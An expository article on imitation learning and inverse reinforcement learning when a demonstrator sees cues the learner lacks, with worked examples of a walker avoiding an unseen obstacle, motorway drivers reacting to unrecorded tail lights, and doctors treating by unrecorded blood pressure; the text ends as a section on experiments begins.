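# Inferring intent when the demonstrator and the learner observe different things

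## Who sees what, and how motives get misread

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns a skill or a goal from recordings of someone else's behaviour. Engineers use it for tasks that are easier to show than to write down, such as tying a knot. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues, 2018) lists ALVINN, a Carnegie Mellon University project of the late 1980s, among the earliest successes. Its small neural network learned to turn images of the road into steering commands and later drove a vehicle across North America.

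The approach assumes that the recording contains whatever the person was reacting to. Osa and colleagues give an example where this assumption fails. A person walks round an obstacle that the robot's sensors don't detect. The robot's data show a curved path across an empty floor, so the robot learns the curve and repeats the detour even when there is no obstacle.

Obstacles like this are fairly common in offices. Many mobile robots map their surroundings with laser pulses, and *GlassGuard* (Guo, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes how the pulses can pass through a glass wall, leaving it off the map. A person notices the frame or a reflection and heads for the door. Guo and colleagues combined the laser with a panoramic camera and recovered 85% of the glass across nine building-scale scenes, which narrows but does not close the gap between what the robot and a person detect.

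Robots also copy detours. The Maniformer Real-World Manipulation Team (2026), in *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality*, trained robot arms on sets of 100 demonstrations and replaced up to 80% of each set with runs in which the operator paused or took a roundabout path. In the most contaminated set, the average path of the robot's wrist was 0.215 metres longer than in the clean one. The trained robot's path grew by 0.194 metres, about 90% of that increase, and the task took 29% longer. The robot reproduced less than half of the extra jerkiness but nearly all of the extra distance. The detours stood in for the effects of awkward controls and delayed video, not of obstacles the learner couldn't see, so the experiment shows only that robots can learn pointless detours. It doesn't show how a learner comes to treat a sensible detour as a pointless one.

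The walker is the demonstrator and the robot is the learner. The state is how the world is, including where the walker stands, where they are heading, and whether something blocks the way. An observation is the part of the state that one party senses, so the walker's observation includes the obstacle but the robot's does not. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action for each observation, such as "if the way is blocked, go round with probability 1". A reward is a number that represents what the demonstrator wants by scoring how good an outcome is for them. A cost is a reward with the sign flipped.

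Behaviour cloning, the method ALVINN used, copies a demonstrator by predicting their action from the recorded observation, with no account of why they acted. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) instead looks for the reward under which the observed behaviour would make sense, then plans with that reward, which can carry over to situations that nobody demonstrated. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, cite Google Maps, where engineers inferred travellers' route preferences from 110 million trips and improved route quality by 16 to 24%.

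A log of trips leaves out most of what drivers see. A driver who turns off the main road because a lorry has tipped over leaves the same record as one who likes side streets. If the learner infers that the first driver likes side streets, it has made a misattribution, because it has explained the turn by a preference when the cause was something the driver saw and the learner didn't. Explaining the turn as a mistake or chance would also be a misattribution.

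### Three sets of sensors

In the walking example, the same robot records the demonstration and later acts on it, so it is easy to miss that the recording equipment and the trained system can sense different things. *Causal Transfer for Imitation Learning and Decision Making under Sensor-shift* (Etesami and Geiger, 2020) distinguishes what the demonstrator senses, what the recording equipment senses, and what the trained system will sense when it acts. Any two of these can match while the third differs.

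Suppose the engineers fit the robot with a better obstacle detector after they have made all the recordings. The robot now detects the obstacle, but nothing in its data connects obstacles with detours. New recordings would fix this. Suppose instead that the engineers record in a laboratory with cameras on every wall, then send the robot out with only a laser. The data now include the reason for every detour, but the robot lacks the input it would need to use that information. The wall-camera footage is privileged information, meaning information that a teacher has in training but the student will not have in use. New recordings would not help this robot, which needs either another sensor or a different way of walking.

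The obstacle is a hidden cue that shaped the demonstrator's action but is missing from what the learner receives. Statisticians would call it a hidden confounder because it also affects the outcome. The two parties' observations can also differ because they watch the same event from different places, and one can see something that is out of frame for the other. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) gives the example of a merging car that tries to learn from another car in the merging lane while the traffic in front of it partly blocks its view. The recording may also lack the demonstrator's actions. As Osa and colleagues note, motion capture gives the positions of a person's limbs, but not the commands that would put a robot's limbs in the same positions.

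The learner can also know more than the demonstrator, since a robot may measure more accurately and more often than a person can. Steinhardt and Evans, in the AI Alignment Forum's sequence on value learning, imagine someone who walks to a café that has already closed. A learner that knows the opening hours, and assumes the walker does too, will conclude that the walker went out for exercise. In fact, the walker's beliefs (the probabilities an agent assigns to the possible states of the world) were wrong.

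### What a perfect copy does

With a hidden cue, the effect on behaviour cloning has an exact form. Many different states can produce the same observation for the learner, and for all of them it must use one set of action probabilities. The usual training method penalises the clone by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the action the demonstrator took. Over many examples the average penalty is lowest when the clone's probabilities equal the demonstrator's actual frequencies across those states. Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, state this as a proposition about policy averaging:

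π(a|o) = E[π_demonstrator(a|s) | o]

The left side is the probability that a perfect clone takes action a on observation o. The right side is the probability that the demonstrator takes a, averaged over every state s that would look like o to the learner, with each state weighted by how often it came up in training.

In a made-up example, an obstacle blocks the direct path in 30% of runs. Walking straight carries a penalty of 1 if the path is clear and 10 if it is blocked, while the detour carries a penalty of 2 in both cases. The demonstrator can see whether the path is blocked, so they walk straight in the 70% of runs when it is clear and take the detour in the other 30%, for an average penalty of 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 = 1.3.

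The learner's observation is the same in every run, so the formula gives a detour probability of 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.3. The clone therefore takes the detour as often as the demonstrator did, but at random. It detours when there is no obstacle in 21% of runs and walks into the obstacle in another 21%. Always walking straight has an average cost of 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 10 = 3.7, so the clone's average cost is 0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × 3.7 = 3.19.

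A learner that cannot see the obstacle could have done much better by always taking the detour, for a loss of 2. The imitation gap is the performance a learner loses, however much data it has, because it cannot see what the demonstrator acted on. Here the gap is 3.19 − 1.3 = 1.89. Of that, 0.7 comes from not seeing the obstacle and is unavoidable for any policy without the cue. The other 1.19 comes from copying the demonstrator.

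More demonstrations do not help. After a million runs the frequencies are still 70 and 30. The average penalty stops falling at about 0.61, which is where it would stop if the demonstrator had tossed a weighted coin before each walk. Nothing in the record tells the two apart. The clone also carries its frequencies with it. Put it in a building with no obstacles at all and it still goes round in 30% of runs, as in the story from Osa and colleagues. (In their telling the robot simply learns the detour, which is what the formula gives if something stood in the way in every demonstration.)

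A clone that can output only one path behaves differently. Osa and colleagues explain that the standard way of fitting a simple model to data with two peaks averages over the peaks. If the real detour swings out by a metre, this kind of fit can produce a path 30 centimetres to the side of the straight line. No demonstrator ever took that path, and it may well clip the obstacle.

Extra information that only the demonstrator has, such as the colour of the walls the walker saw, does no harm by itself. In *RAIL*, Mammadov, Zuidberg Dos Martires and Stork (2026) give a sufficient condition for no gap, which is that once the student's observation is fixed, the rest of what the teacher observes doesn't affect the teacher's action. If the teacher acts differently in two states that look identical to the student, and such states come up with any frequency, no student can match the teacher exactly.

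The harm a mismatch does depends on the stakes. According to *IGDrivSim* (2024), a self-driving benchmark, imitation fails outright if the policy that is best given the demonstrator's view is not best given the learner's. The learner may then have to depart from the demonstrations to do well.

### What reward inference does with the same record

It might seem that inferring the walker's goal would avoid all this, since the walker wanted nothing stranger than to arrive cheaply. An IRL method needs a model of how wants turn into choices, though. The usual one is the softmax, or Boltzmann-rational, model, which *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) describes as the default account of random-looking choice in reinforcement learning. As Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, write it for the simplest case, the probability of choosing an option c is

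P(c) = exp(β × r(c)) / the sum of exp(β × r) over all the options

where r is the reward and β measures how reliably the demonstrator picks the better option. At β = 0 they choose blindly, and as β grows they hardly ever pick the worse one.

When the learner fits this model to the walker's record, it has no variable for the obstacle, so it assigns a single reward to each path and attributes the variation to noise. The model sets the ratio of the two probabilities equal to exp(β × the difference in reward). With β = 1, a split of 70% straight and 30% detour gives a difference of ln(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85 in favour of the straight path. A different β would change the size of this difference but not its sign. A planner that maximises the inferred reward therefore walks straight every time, hits the obstacle in 30% of runs, and incurs an average penalty of 3.7.

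| Who is walking | Detours | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrator, who sees the obstacle | 30% of runs, when blocked | 1.30 |
| Learner that always goes round | every run | 2.00 |
| Behaviour clone | 30% of runs, at random | 3.19 |
| Planner with the inferred reward | never | 3.70 |

The two methods fail differently on the same data. The clone keeps the demonstrator's mixture of paths but loses the timing that made it sensible. Reward inference turns the mixture into a mild preference for the straight path, so the planner always takes the straight path. Both methods perform much worse than a policy the learner could have used.

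The inferred reward is wrong because the softmax formula uses how often the demonstrator chose each path to estimate how much better that path was. The demonstrator's choices show only how often each path was better, not by how much. Walking straight was better than the detour by 1 in 70% of runs and worse by 8 in the other 30%, so on average it was worse by 1.7. In this example, a learner without sight should walk straight only if obstacles turn up in fewer than one run in nine, but a learner following the inferred reward walks straight whenever they turn up in fewer than half.

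The softmax formula can still be justified when the observer misses some of what the person sees. Rawat and Rust explain that in a fully described decision problem the best policy almost always picks a single action in each state, so choices that look random need explaining. Economists suppose that the person responds to things the observer cannot see, which makes a perfectly deterministic chooser look random from outside. The softmax formula follows if these unseen things act like independent shocks to the reward of each option, all drawn from a particular bell-like distribution (the extreme value distribution). If the walker's hidden cue had been like this, a learner without sight would have been right to go straight every time. An obstacle is different because it is uncommon, carries a large penalty, and affects only one path.

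Jeon and colleagues describe a related risk. A demonstration doesn't show what options the person had, so the learner has to assume them and may assume wrongly. On blocked days the walker chose between a detour and a collision, but in the robot's model the alternative to the detour was a clear floor. Steinhardt and Evans describe the same error. They explain that if a model leaves out information people have, a plan that was optimal for them looks irrational, and that if it includes an option they didn't have, the learner may conclude that they place a high value on avoiding that option.

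In experiments in *Task-Guided Inverse Reinforcement Learning Under Partial Information* (2021), policies with no memory did 57% worse when the demonstrator and learner had different information. With limited memory, the loss was 18%. A learner that remembers earlier observations can distinguish more of the states that look alike at any one moment, so it averages over fewer of them. Adding a formal specification of the task to the demonstrations removed nearly all of the loss. This fits the explanation that the loss comes from misreading the demonstrator's choices, since a specification describes the goal directly.

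### The best policy may be one that nobody demonstrated

Always taking the detour at least uses moves that the demonstrator showed. Weihs and colleagues constructed a case in which the demonstrator never shows the moves the learner needs. An agent faces several doors. The first needs a long code and hides a prize of 1. The others need no code. One of them hides a prize of 2 and the rest a penalty of 2, and the good door changes from one episode to the next. A teacher that knows the good door opens it at once and gets 2. A student without that knowledge sees no pattern in the teacher's choices, so it learns to pick at random among the doors that need no code. With four doors in total, its average return is −2/3. It could get 1 by learning the code, but the teacher never uses the first door, so no demonstration shows any of the code being entered.

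The same thing happens with the walker if the learning robot can stop and probe the floor ahead at a cost of 0.2. Probing and then choosing the right path costs 1.5 on average, which is less than the blind detour. The demonstrator never probes because it doesn't need to. Vuorio, Fellows and Lu (2024) make the general point in *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* that a demonstrator who sees the whole state will not demonstrate the information-gathering that a less informed learner needs. Their method infers a range of plausible rewards from the demonstrations, then computes the best policy given what the learner can observe. In their experiments, the resulting agent explored when it could observe less than the demonstrator, while an agent trained by plain imitation did not.

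To get there they had to add an assumption about the penalty for exploratory behaviour that nobody had demonstrated. Judging by the walking example, some assumption of this kind seems hard to avoid. If the recordings included the obstacle, the learner would know exactly when the walker went round it. A sensible walker goes round whenever the penalty for a collision is more than 2. But a robot that will later have to walk without sight, and cannot probe, should always take the detour only if the penalty is more than about 4.3. At a penalty of 3 it should walk straight and at 10 it should take the detour, yet the demonstrations are identical in both cases. Several reward functions can account for the same behaviour, a general difficulty that Rawat and Rust call the identification problem. The choice between 3 and 10 would not matter here to a learner that will see everything the demonstrator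 saw, but it matters to this robot because it has to weigh a risk that the demonstrator never ran.

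## A driver filmed from above, with the lead car's lights out of view

The obstacle in the walking example was invented, but real recordings have similar gaps. The highD dataset contains the positions and speeds of cars that researchers filmed by drone over several stretches of German motorway. A driver following another car watches its tail lights as well as its distance, but the dataset doesn't include the lights. In the data, drivers at the same speed and the same distance from the car in front sometimes brake and sometimes don't. In *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim (2022) ask when a learner could still match the driver.

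### What the missing light affects

The harm depends on what else the light affects, which Zhang and colleagues work out with a causal diagram. This is a drawing with a node for each quantity and an arrow from each cause to whatever it directly affects. Theirs has four nodes:

- Z, the recorded positions and speeds of both cars
- L, the lead car's tail light, which the drone does not record
- X, the driver's acceleration
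- Y, the driver's reward, which nobody records

Z and L both have arrows to X, because the driver responds to both. Z, L and X all have arrows to Y, because how well the drive goes depends on all three. Z also has an arrow to L. Like the walker's obstacle, the light is a hidden confounder.

When a trained car replaces the driver, only the arrows into X change, so the lead car still slows down after its light comes on. The trained car sets X by its own policy π, which can use Z but not L. The notation do(π) means that policy π has replaced the driver. Imitation succeeds if P(y | do(π)) = P(y), meaning that each level of reward comes up as often for the trained car as it did for the driver.

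A diagram also determines which quantities can be correlated. Two quantities can be correlated because they share a cause, as in X ← L → Y, or because one affects the other through a chain, as in Z → L → Y. In both cases, the correlation disappears if we look only at occasions when L has the same value. But when two arrows point into the same quantity, fixing that quantity creates a correlation between its causes. For example, rain and a lawn sprinkler both wet the pavement and are otherwise unrelated, but if the pavement is wet and the sprinkler was off, it must have rained.

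### A perfect clone that scores half

Zhang and colleagues give a small example in which every quantity is 0 or 1. The symbol ⊕ (exclusive or) gives 1 if its two inputs differ and 0 if they match, and ¬ turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0. Z and a further unrecorded quantity U are independent tosses of a fair coin, and the rest follows from them:

L = Z ⊕ U

X = Z ⊕ ¬L

Y = X ⊕ Z ⊕ L

This gives four equally common situations.

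| Z (recorded) | L (not recorded) | Driver's X | Reward if X = 0 | Reward if X = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The driver picks the rewarded action every time and scores 1. If X = 1 means accelerating, the driver accelerates when the light is off in the top half of the table and when it is on in the bottom half. This reversal doesn't happen on real roads, but the example includes it so that Z affects everything else without giving any clue, on its own, about what to do.

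Any quantity ⊕ itself is 0, so Z ⊕ L = Z ⊕ Z ⊕ U = U, and the reward simplifies to Y = X ⊕ U. A learner that sees only Z will choose X = 1 with some probability p. Whatever Z is, U is still a fair coin, so the learner's chance of a reward is

p × ½ + (1 − p) × ½ = ½

The p cancels out, so a perfect clone, which accelerates half the time, scores 0.5, the same as a car that always accelerates or never does. In the walking example, a cautious policy could have avoided most of the clone's loss. Here the whole loss comes from not seeing the light, so no policy can do better without seeing it.

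Reward inference also fails. At each value of Z the driver accelerates half the time, so the softmax model gives β × (difference in reward) = ln(0.5/0.5) = 0. The driver appears indifferent between accelerating and braking, although one action earns the full reward and the other earns none. This inferred reward is harmless for a car that can't see the light, because both actions do score 0.5 on average. It would become harmful if engineers later gave the car a forward camera, because a planner using this reward would still score both actions equally, whatever the camera detected.

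### When a hidden cue does no harm

Zhang and colleagues' test for whether imitation can work is the π-backdoor criterion. Take a set C of recorded quantities that the learner can use when it acts. Erase every arrow that leaves X, so that the action no longer has any effect on the reward. If X and Y are now uncorrelated whenever C is fixed, then C passes. In symbols,

(Y ⊥ X | C) in the diagram without the arrows out of X

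If some set C passes, the learner can match the driver by cloning from C alone, with π(x|c) = P(x|c).

This is sufficient because, when C passes, the driver's rewards follow the formula

P(y) = Σ P(c) × P(x|c) × P(y | do(x), c)

where the sum runs over all values of x and c. Putting the clone in the driver's place changes only the middle factor, from P(x|c) to π(x|c), and these are equal. The learner never has to find out what the reward is.

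The criterion is also necessary, because if no set passes, some chain of hidden causes connects the action to the reward and nothing in the recordings can break it. Zhang and colleagues show that any such diagram is compatible with a world like the one in the table. They make each hidden cause along the chain a coin toss that affects the reward by two routes. The two effects cancel while the demonstrator acts, so the reward is certain. A learner that can't see the coin breaks one of the routes, and the reward becomes a coin toss under every policy. Someone who has only the diagram can't rule this world out, so no policy comes with a guarantee. Imitation may work much better in the real world. If the light hardly mattered, a clone would do almost as well as the driver, but the diagram doesn't show how strong each arrow is.

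The motorway diagram fails the test because of the path X ← L → Y. Fixing L would close it, but the drone didn't record L. Without the arrow from L to Y, the diagram would pass, because the two remaining paths, X ← Z → Y and X ← L ← Z → Y, both close when Z is fixed. This could describe a driver who eases off out of habit whenever a light comes on, on a road where the recorded gap and speeds already cover everything that matters. The clone will ease off at random moments, but the timing doesn't affect the reward. Unlike the condition from *RAIL*, the π-backdoor criterion allows the demonstrator's action to depend on hidden information, as long as that information has no other route to the reward.

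Using everything in the recording can make a clone perform worse. Zhang and colleagues add a car on the left, whose braking W depends on both the light and the weather. The weather also affects the reward, and the drone records neither the light nor the weather. In a version where every variable is 0 or 1, the light and the weather are each 1 about 62% of the time, and W is 1 only when both are. The driver sets X equal to the light and earns a reward when X differs from the weather, averaging 0.472. A clone that ignores W also averages 0.472, while one that uses it averages 0.292.

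Knowing W helps the clone predict the driver's choices but makes it drive worse. When W = 1, the driver always chooses X = 1 and scores 0, and the clone that uses W does exactly the same. In the other runs, the driver averages 0.76 because the light and the weather usually differ, while the clone, which can see neither, averages 0.47.

Zhang and colleagues repeated the test with real car speeds from highD and invented values for the light, weather and reward. The total difference between the driver's distribution of rewards and the clone's was 0.0018 when the clone used only the front car's speed and 0.2937 when it also used W.

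### Using the observed probabilities

The frequencies in the recordings sometimes offer a way out when the diagram alone does not. The learner needs a recorded result S through which the action has all its effect on the reward. If it can make S come out as often as it did for the driver, the rewards will match too. To do this it has to know how each action changes S, which the hidden cause obscures. It can work this out if the action affects S only through another recorded quantity M that the hidden cause doesn't directly affect:

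P(s | do(x)) = Σₘ P(m|x) × Σₓ′ P(s|x′, m) × P(x′)

Here x′ runs over the actions the driver might have taken. The formula, called front-door adjustment, calculates how the action changes M and then how M changes S, and the hidden cause does not distort either step.

In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, S = 1 in 82% of the driver's runs. By the formula, a learner that always chooses action 0 would match this, while one that always chooses action 1 would get S = 1 in 18% of runs. The driver chose action 0 in only 82% of runs, and a clone that copies this frequency gets S = 1 in 0.82 × 0.82 + 0.18 × 0.18 ≈ 70% of runs.

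This works only if the driver's rate lies between the rates for the two actions. Zhang and colleagues generated 100,000 random models of this kind and found that about half met this condition. In those models, the average error in the reward distribution was 0.0016 for their method and 0.0147 for a plain clone. When they used pictures of handwritten digits for M, the errors were 0.0634 and 0.1900.

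This would be hard to apply to the motorway. The obvious candidate for M is the gap a second later, but when the lead car brakes, its light comes on and the gap changes, so the gap depends on the hidden cause as well as on the driver.

### Correcting for the sensor

Etesami and Geiger consider the same kind of footage, but the missing light is a turn signal. A car in the slow lane signals to pull out, a driver coming up in the fast lane slows down, and the car pulls out. Without the signal, the data show only that the car pulls out when the driver slows and stays put when they don't. A learner could conclude that it can accelerate at any time because the other car will adjust, and this could cause a crash. Shao (2025), in *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, describes the same error with air fares. Ticket prices and sales both rise in the holidays, so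 a learner may conclude that higher prices increase sales.

Etesami and Geiger's remedy is to use what engineers know about the sensor. Suppose they know how likely each reading is in each state of the world. Then

P(action, reading) = Σ P(reading | state) × P(action, state)

with the sum over all states. The left side comes from the recordings and the first factor on the right from the engineers, so the learner can solve for the rest.

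Suppose the light is on half the time, drivers brake whenever it is on and never otherwise, and a detector reads the light correctly 80% of the time. A plain clone would brake on 80% of "on" readings and 20% of "off" readings. In the recordings, drivers brake with an "on" reading in 40% of all cases and with an "off" reading in 10%. If a is the share of all cases in which drivers brake with the light on, and b the share in which they brake with it off, then 0.8a + 0.2b = 0.4 and 0.2a + 0.8b = 0.1. The solution is a = 0.5 and b = 0, which matches the drivers' actual rule. Without a detector, the only equation is a + b = 0.5, which fits any split of the braking between light on and light off. The method can therefore correct for noise, but when a cue is missing altogether it can only narrow down the possibilities.

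In a test on highD, Etesami and Geiger blurred the recorded motion of one car and estimated how it responded to the car in front. Given enough data, the exact correction had a lower error than a simpler method based on averages, though its results varied more. They left indicator lights out of this test because they had no true values to compare against. In a separate simulation, the recordings lacked the light but the trained car could detect it. They chose among the policies that fitted the data by adding a rule about how the car should change speed when the light was on or off, which supplied part of what the learner was meant to find out.

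### Horns the cameras can't hear

Sometimes the learner can infer the hidden cue from other recorded quantities. In an example from *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Kumor, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2022), a driver reacts to car horns, but the recordings have no sound. The horns depend entirely on where the surrounding cars are. A learner with cameras on all sides can work out when a horn would sound and match the driver's perfect score of 1. Without the side camera, every policy scores 0.5.

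Kumor and colleagues also extend the criterion from single actions to sequences. Their method checks the last action first, replaces it with the learner's version, then moves to the one before. An action passes if it meets the π-backdoor criterion in the diagram altered by these replacements, or if it no longer affects the reward once the learner has taken over the later actions. The second condition covers cases where the learner has to guess at first but gets information about the hidden cue before its next action. If that next action depends only on this information, it can cancel the effect of a bad guess.

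In 10,000 random models with this structure, the average error in the reward was 0.04% for a clone that used the inputs selected by the paper's method and 0.26% for one that used all available inputs. The difference is small, probably because few random models depend heavily on the hidden cue. In another diagram, where the criterion rules out imitation, the ordinary methods still returned policies without warning, and the average error was 0.19%.

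### Inferring the cue from what happened before

A learner that remembers the last few seconds can often infer that a light came on, because the lead car has started to slow. It will react later than the driver did, but it no longer has to act at random. However, memory creates a new problem. *Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference* (Vuorio, de Haan and colleagues, 2022) describes drivers who slow down because the forecast warned of ice. A car trained on their trips learns that fast driving goes with dry roads. Once it is driving itself, it may infer from its own high speed that there is no ice.

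They study this error with five slot machines. One pays out three-quarters of the time and the others a quarter of the time. The demonstrator knows which is the good one and plays it 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. The learner starts with no idea, so it gives each machine a 20% chance of being the good one. Suppose it picks a machine at random and wins nothing. Bayes' rule puts the chance that this is the good machine at

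(0.2 × 0.25) / (0.2 × 0.25 + 0.8 × 0.75) ≈ 8%

An ordinary clone with memory has learned from demonstrations in which the choice itself was evidence. It therefore multiplies in the demonstrator's 60% and 10% as well:

(0.2 × 0.6 × 0.25) / (0.2 × 0.6 × 0.25 + 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.75) ≈ 33%

After a loss, the clone is more confident in the machine than before. In the experiment, it tended to repeat its own early choices.

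The learner can correct this by treating only the world's responses as evidence, not its own actions. Vuorio and colleagues first let the learner explore to train a model that infers the hidden cue from how the world responds. They then use this model to estimate the cue in each demonstration, and clone the demonstrator's actions given that estimate. With the slot machines, the learned policy closely matched the correct one. In three simulated control tasks, it beat the ordinary clone. It also matched a learner that could ask the demonstrator for advice during training in two of those tasks, and came close in the third.

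Swamy and colleagues (2022) proposed inverse reinforcement learning for this problem, and in theory it can recover the demonstrator's performance. When Vuorio and colleagues tried a method of this type, it beat the clone in one of the three control tasks and did worse in the other two.

Their method assumes that the cue stays the same for the whole run. This suits ice better than a tail light, which may change every few seconds. Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, let the cue change and also allow for noise that neither party sees. In their example, airline staff set fares with seasonal demand in mind, but fluctuating costs that they don't yet know about also affect the final price. The learner should infer the seasonal demand and ignore the costs. On the motorway, a gust of wind that pushes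 the car forward would correspond to the costs, since the driver never intended the extra speed.

They write the recorded action as the intended action plus noise, and assume that noise at one moment has nothing to do with noise k steps earlier. If so, whatever older history predicts about the current action must come from the demonstrator's intention. The learner therefore looks for a policy π that satisfies

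E[aₜ − π(hₜ) | hₜ₋ₖ] = 0

where aₜ is the recorded action, hₜ is the history up to the present and hₜ₋ₖ is the history up to k steps ago. In other words, once the policy has accounted for the intended part of the action, nothing in the older history should predict what is left.

Shao and colleagues trained their method on 40 simulated runs of 500 steps each. In the airline task, clones with and without memory earned little more than a random policy. A method that corrected for noise but ignored the cue did better, and the method that handled both did best. When the noise lasted 20 steps, this advantage nearly disappeared, because history that old contained little information about current demand. The learner also needs to know k or an upper limit on it, and Shao and colleagues acknowledge that the data generally can't confirm the value.

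### When the true cause is in view

Causal confusion is a different problem that can produce similar behavior. De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) studied it in learners that see everything the demonstrator sees. Suppose a camera inside the car films both the road and a brake indicator on the dashboard. A driver who has just started braking usually keeps braking for a moment, so the indicator predicts braking very well. A clone may learn to brake when the indicator is on and largely ignore the road. Such a clone won't start braking when it drives by itself, because the indicator comes on only after braking has begun.

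A learner that is missing the tail light needs another sensor or some way to infer the light, whereas a learner with causal confusion already has the information it needs and may improve if engineers cover the dashboard. Jamshidi, Akbari and Kiyavash (2023) note in *Causal Imitability Under Context-Specific Independence Relations* that more data can make causally confused learners worse. De Haan and colleagues addressed causal confusion with targeted interventions to find out which inputs drive the demonstrator's actions.

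### Who draws the diagram?

The main objection to the π-backdoor criterion is that someone has to know the causal diagram in advance. Kumor and colleagues list this among the limitations of their work, but argue that any agent faced with hidden causes needs this kind of knowledge. The exclusive-or example supports their argument. Its recorded Z and X look like two unrelated coin tosses, and they would look the same if the driver were accelerating at random on an empty road, where a clone would do as well as the driver. Even with unlimited data, the learner couldn't tell which of the two worlds it was in.

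The diagram is easier to supply because it needs only the arrows, not their strengths. Any driver could confirm that tail lights affect both how people drive and whether they crash. But someone who draws the arrow from L to X and forgets the one from L to Y will get a guarantee that imitation works when it may not. An unnecessary arrow is safer, since at worst it makes a solvable problem look unsolvable. Nobody can draw an arrow from a cause they haven't thought of, so the criterion is more useful for gaps that engineers already suspect.

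More detailed knowledge can make imitation possible in more cases. In an example from Jamshidi and colleagues, drivers respond to a speed limit that the recordings leave out. The limit doesn't affect their speed in heavy traffic, so a clone can match them there, though not on an open road. In a simulated pricing problem, a method that used facts of this kind earned an average reward of 1.358, compared with 1.367 for the demonstrator and about 1.19 for two plain clones. However, someone has to supply these facts too, and Jamshidi and colleagues prove that deciding whether imitation is possible becomes NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case.

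The methods based on history don't need a full diagram, but they make other assumptions, such as a cue that never changes or noise that fades within k steps. Shao warns that causal methods often require strong assumptions that real applications may not satisfy. In the motorway example, the diagram's arrows are in little doubt, and the practical solution is to record the lights, for example with a camera in the following car. Where nobody can draw the arrows with confidence, researchers can still try to measure how much of the demonstrator's behaviour the recordings leave unexplained.

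## A doctor's choices without the reading that explained them

In *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026) give an example in which doctors give treatment A to the 25% of patients with low blood pressure and treatment B to everyone else. Each patient gets the treatment that suits them best, but the dataset leaves out blood pressure. The researchers point out that ordinary IRL might infer that B is the better treatment and that a quarter of the decisions were mistakes.

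A softmax model with β = 1, fitted to the 75/25 split, gives B an advantage of ln(0.75/0.25) ≈ 1.10 over A for every patient, including those who need A.

The doctors may equally well have made no mistakes, and the dataset may be missing whatever made A the better choice for some patients. Which explanation someone favors tends to depend on whether they trust the doctors or the data collection more. Both explanations predict the same 75/25 split among patients who look identical in the data so, as with the walker, more data can't distinguish between them.

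Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove a more general result in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person as a reward plus a planning rule, which turns the reward into actions and contains all the person's biases. For any behaviour and any reward, some planning rule produces that behaviour from that reward. The doctors' choices could even come from wanting their patients to get worse and being consistently bad at making that happen.

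Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem, because some absurd explanations are very simple. One is a planning rule that produces the observed behaviour whatever the reward is. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a realistic account of human biases is more complex than such a rule. Even an observer who knows the environment and the person's policy perfectly therefore needs some assumption about what people want or how they plan, which behaviour alone can't supply. A learner with incomplete records also doesn't know everything the person observed.

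### The smallest adjustment that makes the doctors look right

Benac and colleagues choose to trust the doctors. Their method, minimum-perturbation IRL, estimates how much information must be missing if the doctors' choices were near-optimal. Each patient n gets a set of numbers zₙ, which stands in for whatever the record leaves out about them. The aim is to minimise the total size of these adjustments,

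Σₙ ‖zₙ‖

subject to

Σₙ,ₜ ‖aₙₜ − π*(zₙ, xₙₜ)‖ ≤ ζ

Here xₙₜ is the recorded observation of patient n at time t, aₙₜ is the treatment they received, and π* is the best policy for the inferred reward. The second sum measures how far the recorded treatments are from that policy, and ζ is the largest mismatch the analyst will accept. If ordinary IRL already meets that limit, every adjustment can be zero. At the other extreme, zₙ could list every treatment the patient received, which would fit the data perfectly but give the analyst no new information.

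The size of zₙ is meaningful only if its coefficient in the reward is fixed. Suppose the reward includes a term φ × zₙ, and the learner can choose both φ and zₙ. An adjustment of 4 with φ = 1 has the same effect as an adjustment of 0.004 with φ = 1,000. The learner could therefore make the missing information look arbitrarily small without changing any predicted treatment.

Benac and colleagues prevent this by restricting the reward to the form

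r(zₙ, x, a) = r̄(x, a) + Σₖ κ(x, μₖ) × zₙ,ₖ,ₐ

All patients share the reward r̄. Each μₖ is a point in the space of recorded observations, such as a particular combination of heart rate and temperature. The kernel κ(x, μₖ) = exp(−‖x − μₖ‖² / 2σ²) equals 1 when a patient's readings are exactly at μₖ and falls towards 0 as they move away from it. The height of κ is fixed, so an adjustment of 2 always raises the reward for a treatment by 2 at μₖ. The size of zₙ is the sum of the absolute values of its entries, counted once per patient however many decisions it affects.

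The learner fits the model in two phases. It first sets every adjustment to zero and finds the shared reward that best explains the recorded data. It then freezes this reward and fits the adjustments, with a penalty on their size instead of the hard limit. With the reward frozen, the adjustments can account only for behaviour that the record left unexplained. Another penalty keeps the policy for a patient with no adjustments close to the policy from the first phase, so any improvement must come from the adjustments.

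In the blood-pressure example, suppose that each patient gets one treatment, that β = 1, and that the analyst wants the model to assign 95% probability to the treatment each patient received. That treatment then needs an advantage of ln(0.95/0.05) ≈ 2.94 over the other. The shared reward already favours B by 1.10, so patients who got B need an adjustment of about 1.8 and patients who got A need about 4.0. The average across patients is about 2.4. If the dataset included blood pressure, the shared reward alone could explain every choice, and the adjustments could shrink to almost nothing.

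### Mazes, tumours and intensive care

Benac and colleagues compared their method with ordinary IRL on simulated navigation and brain-tumour treatment, and on real hospital records. The simulated tests used 500 demonstrations per task.

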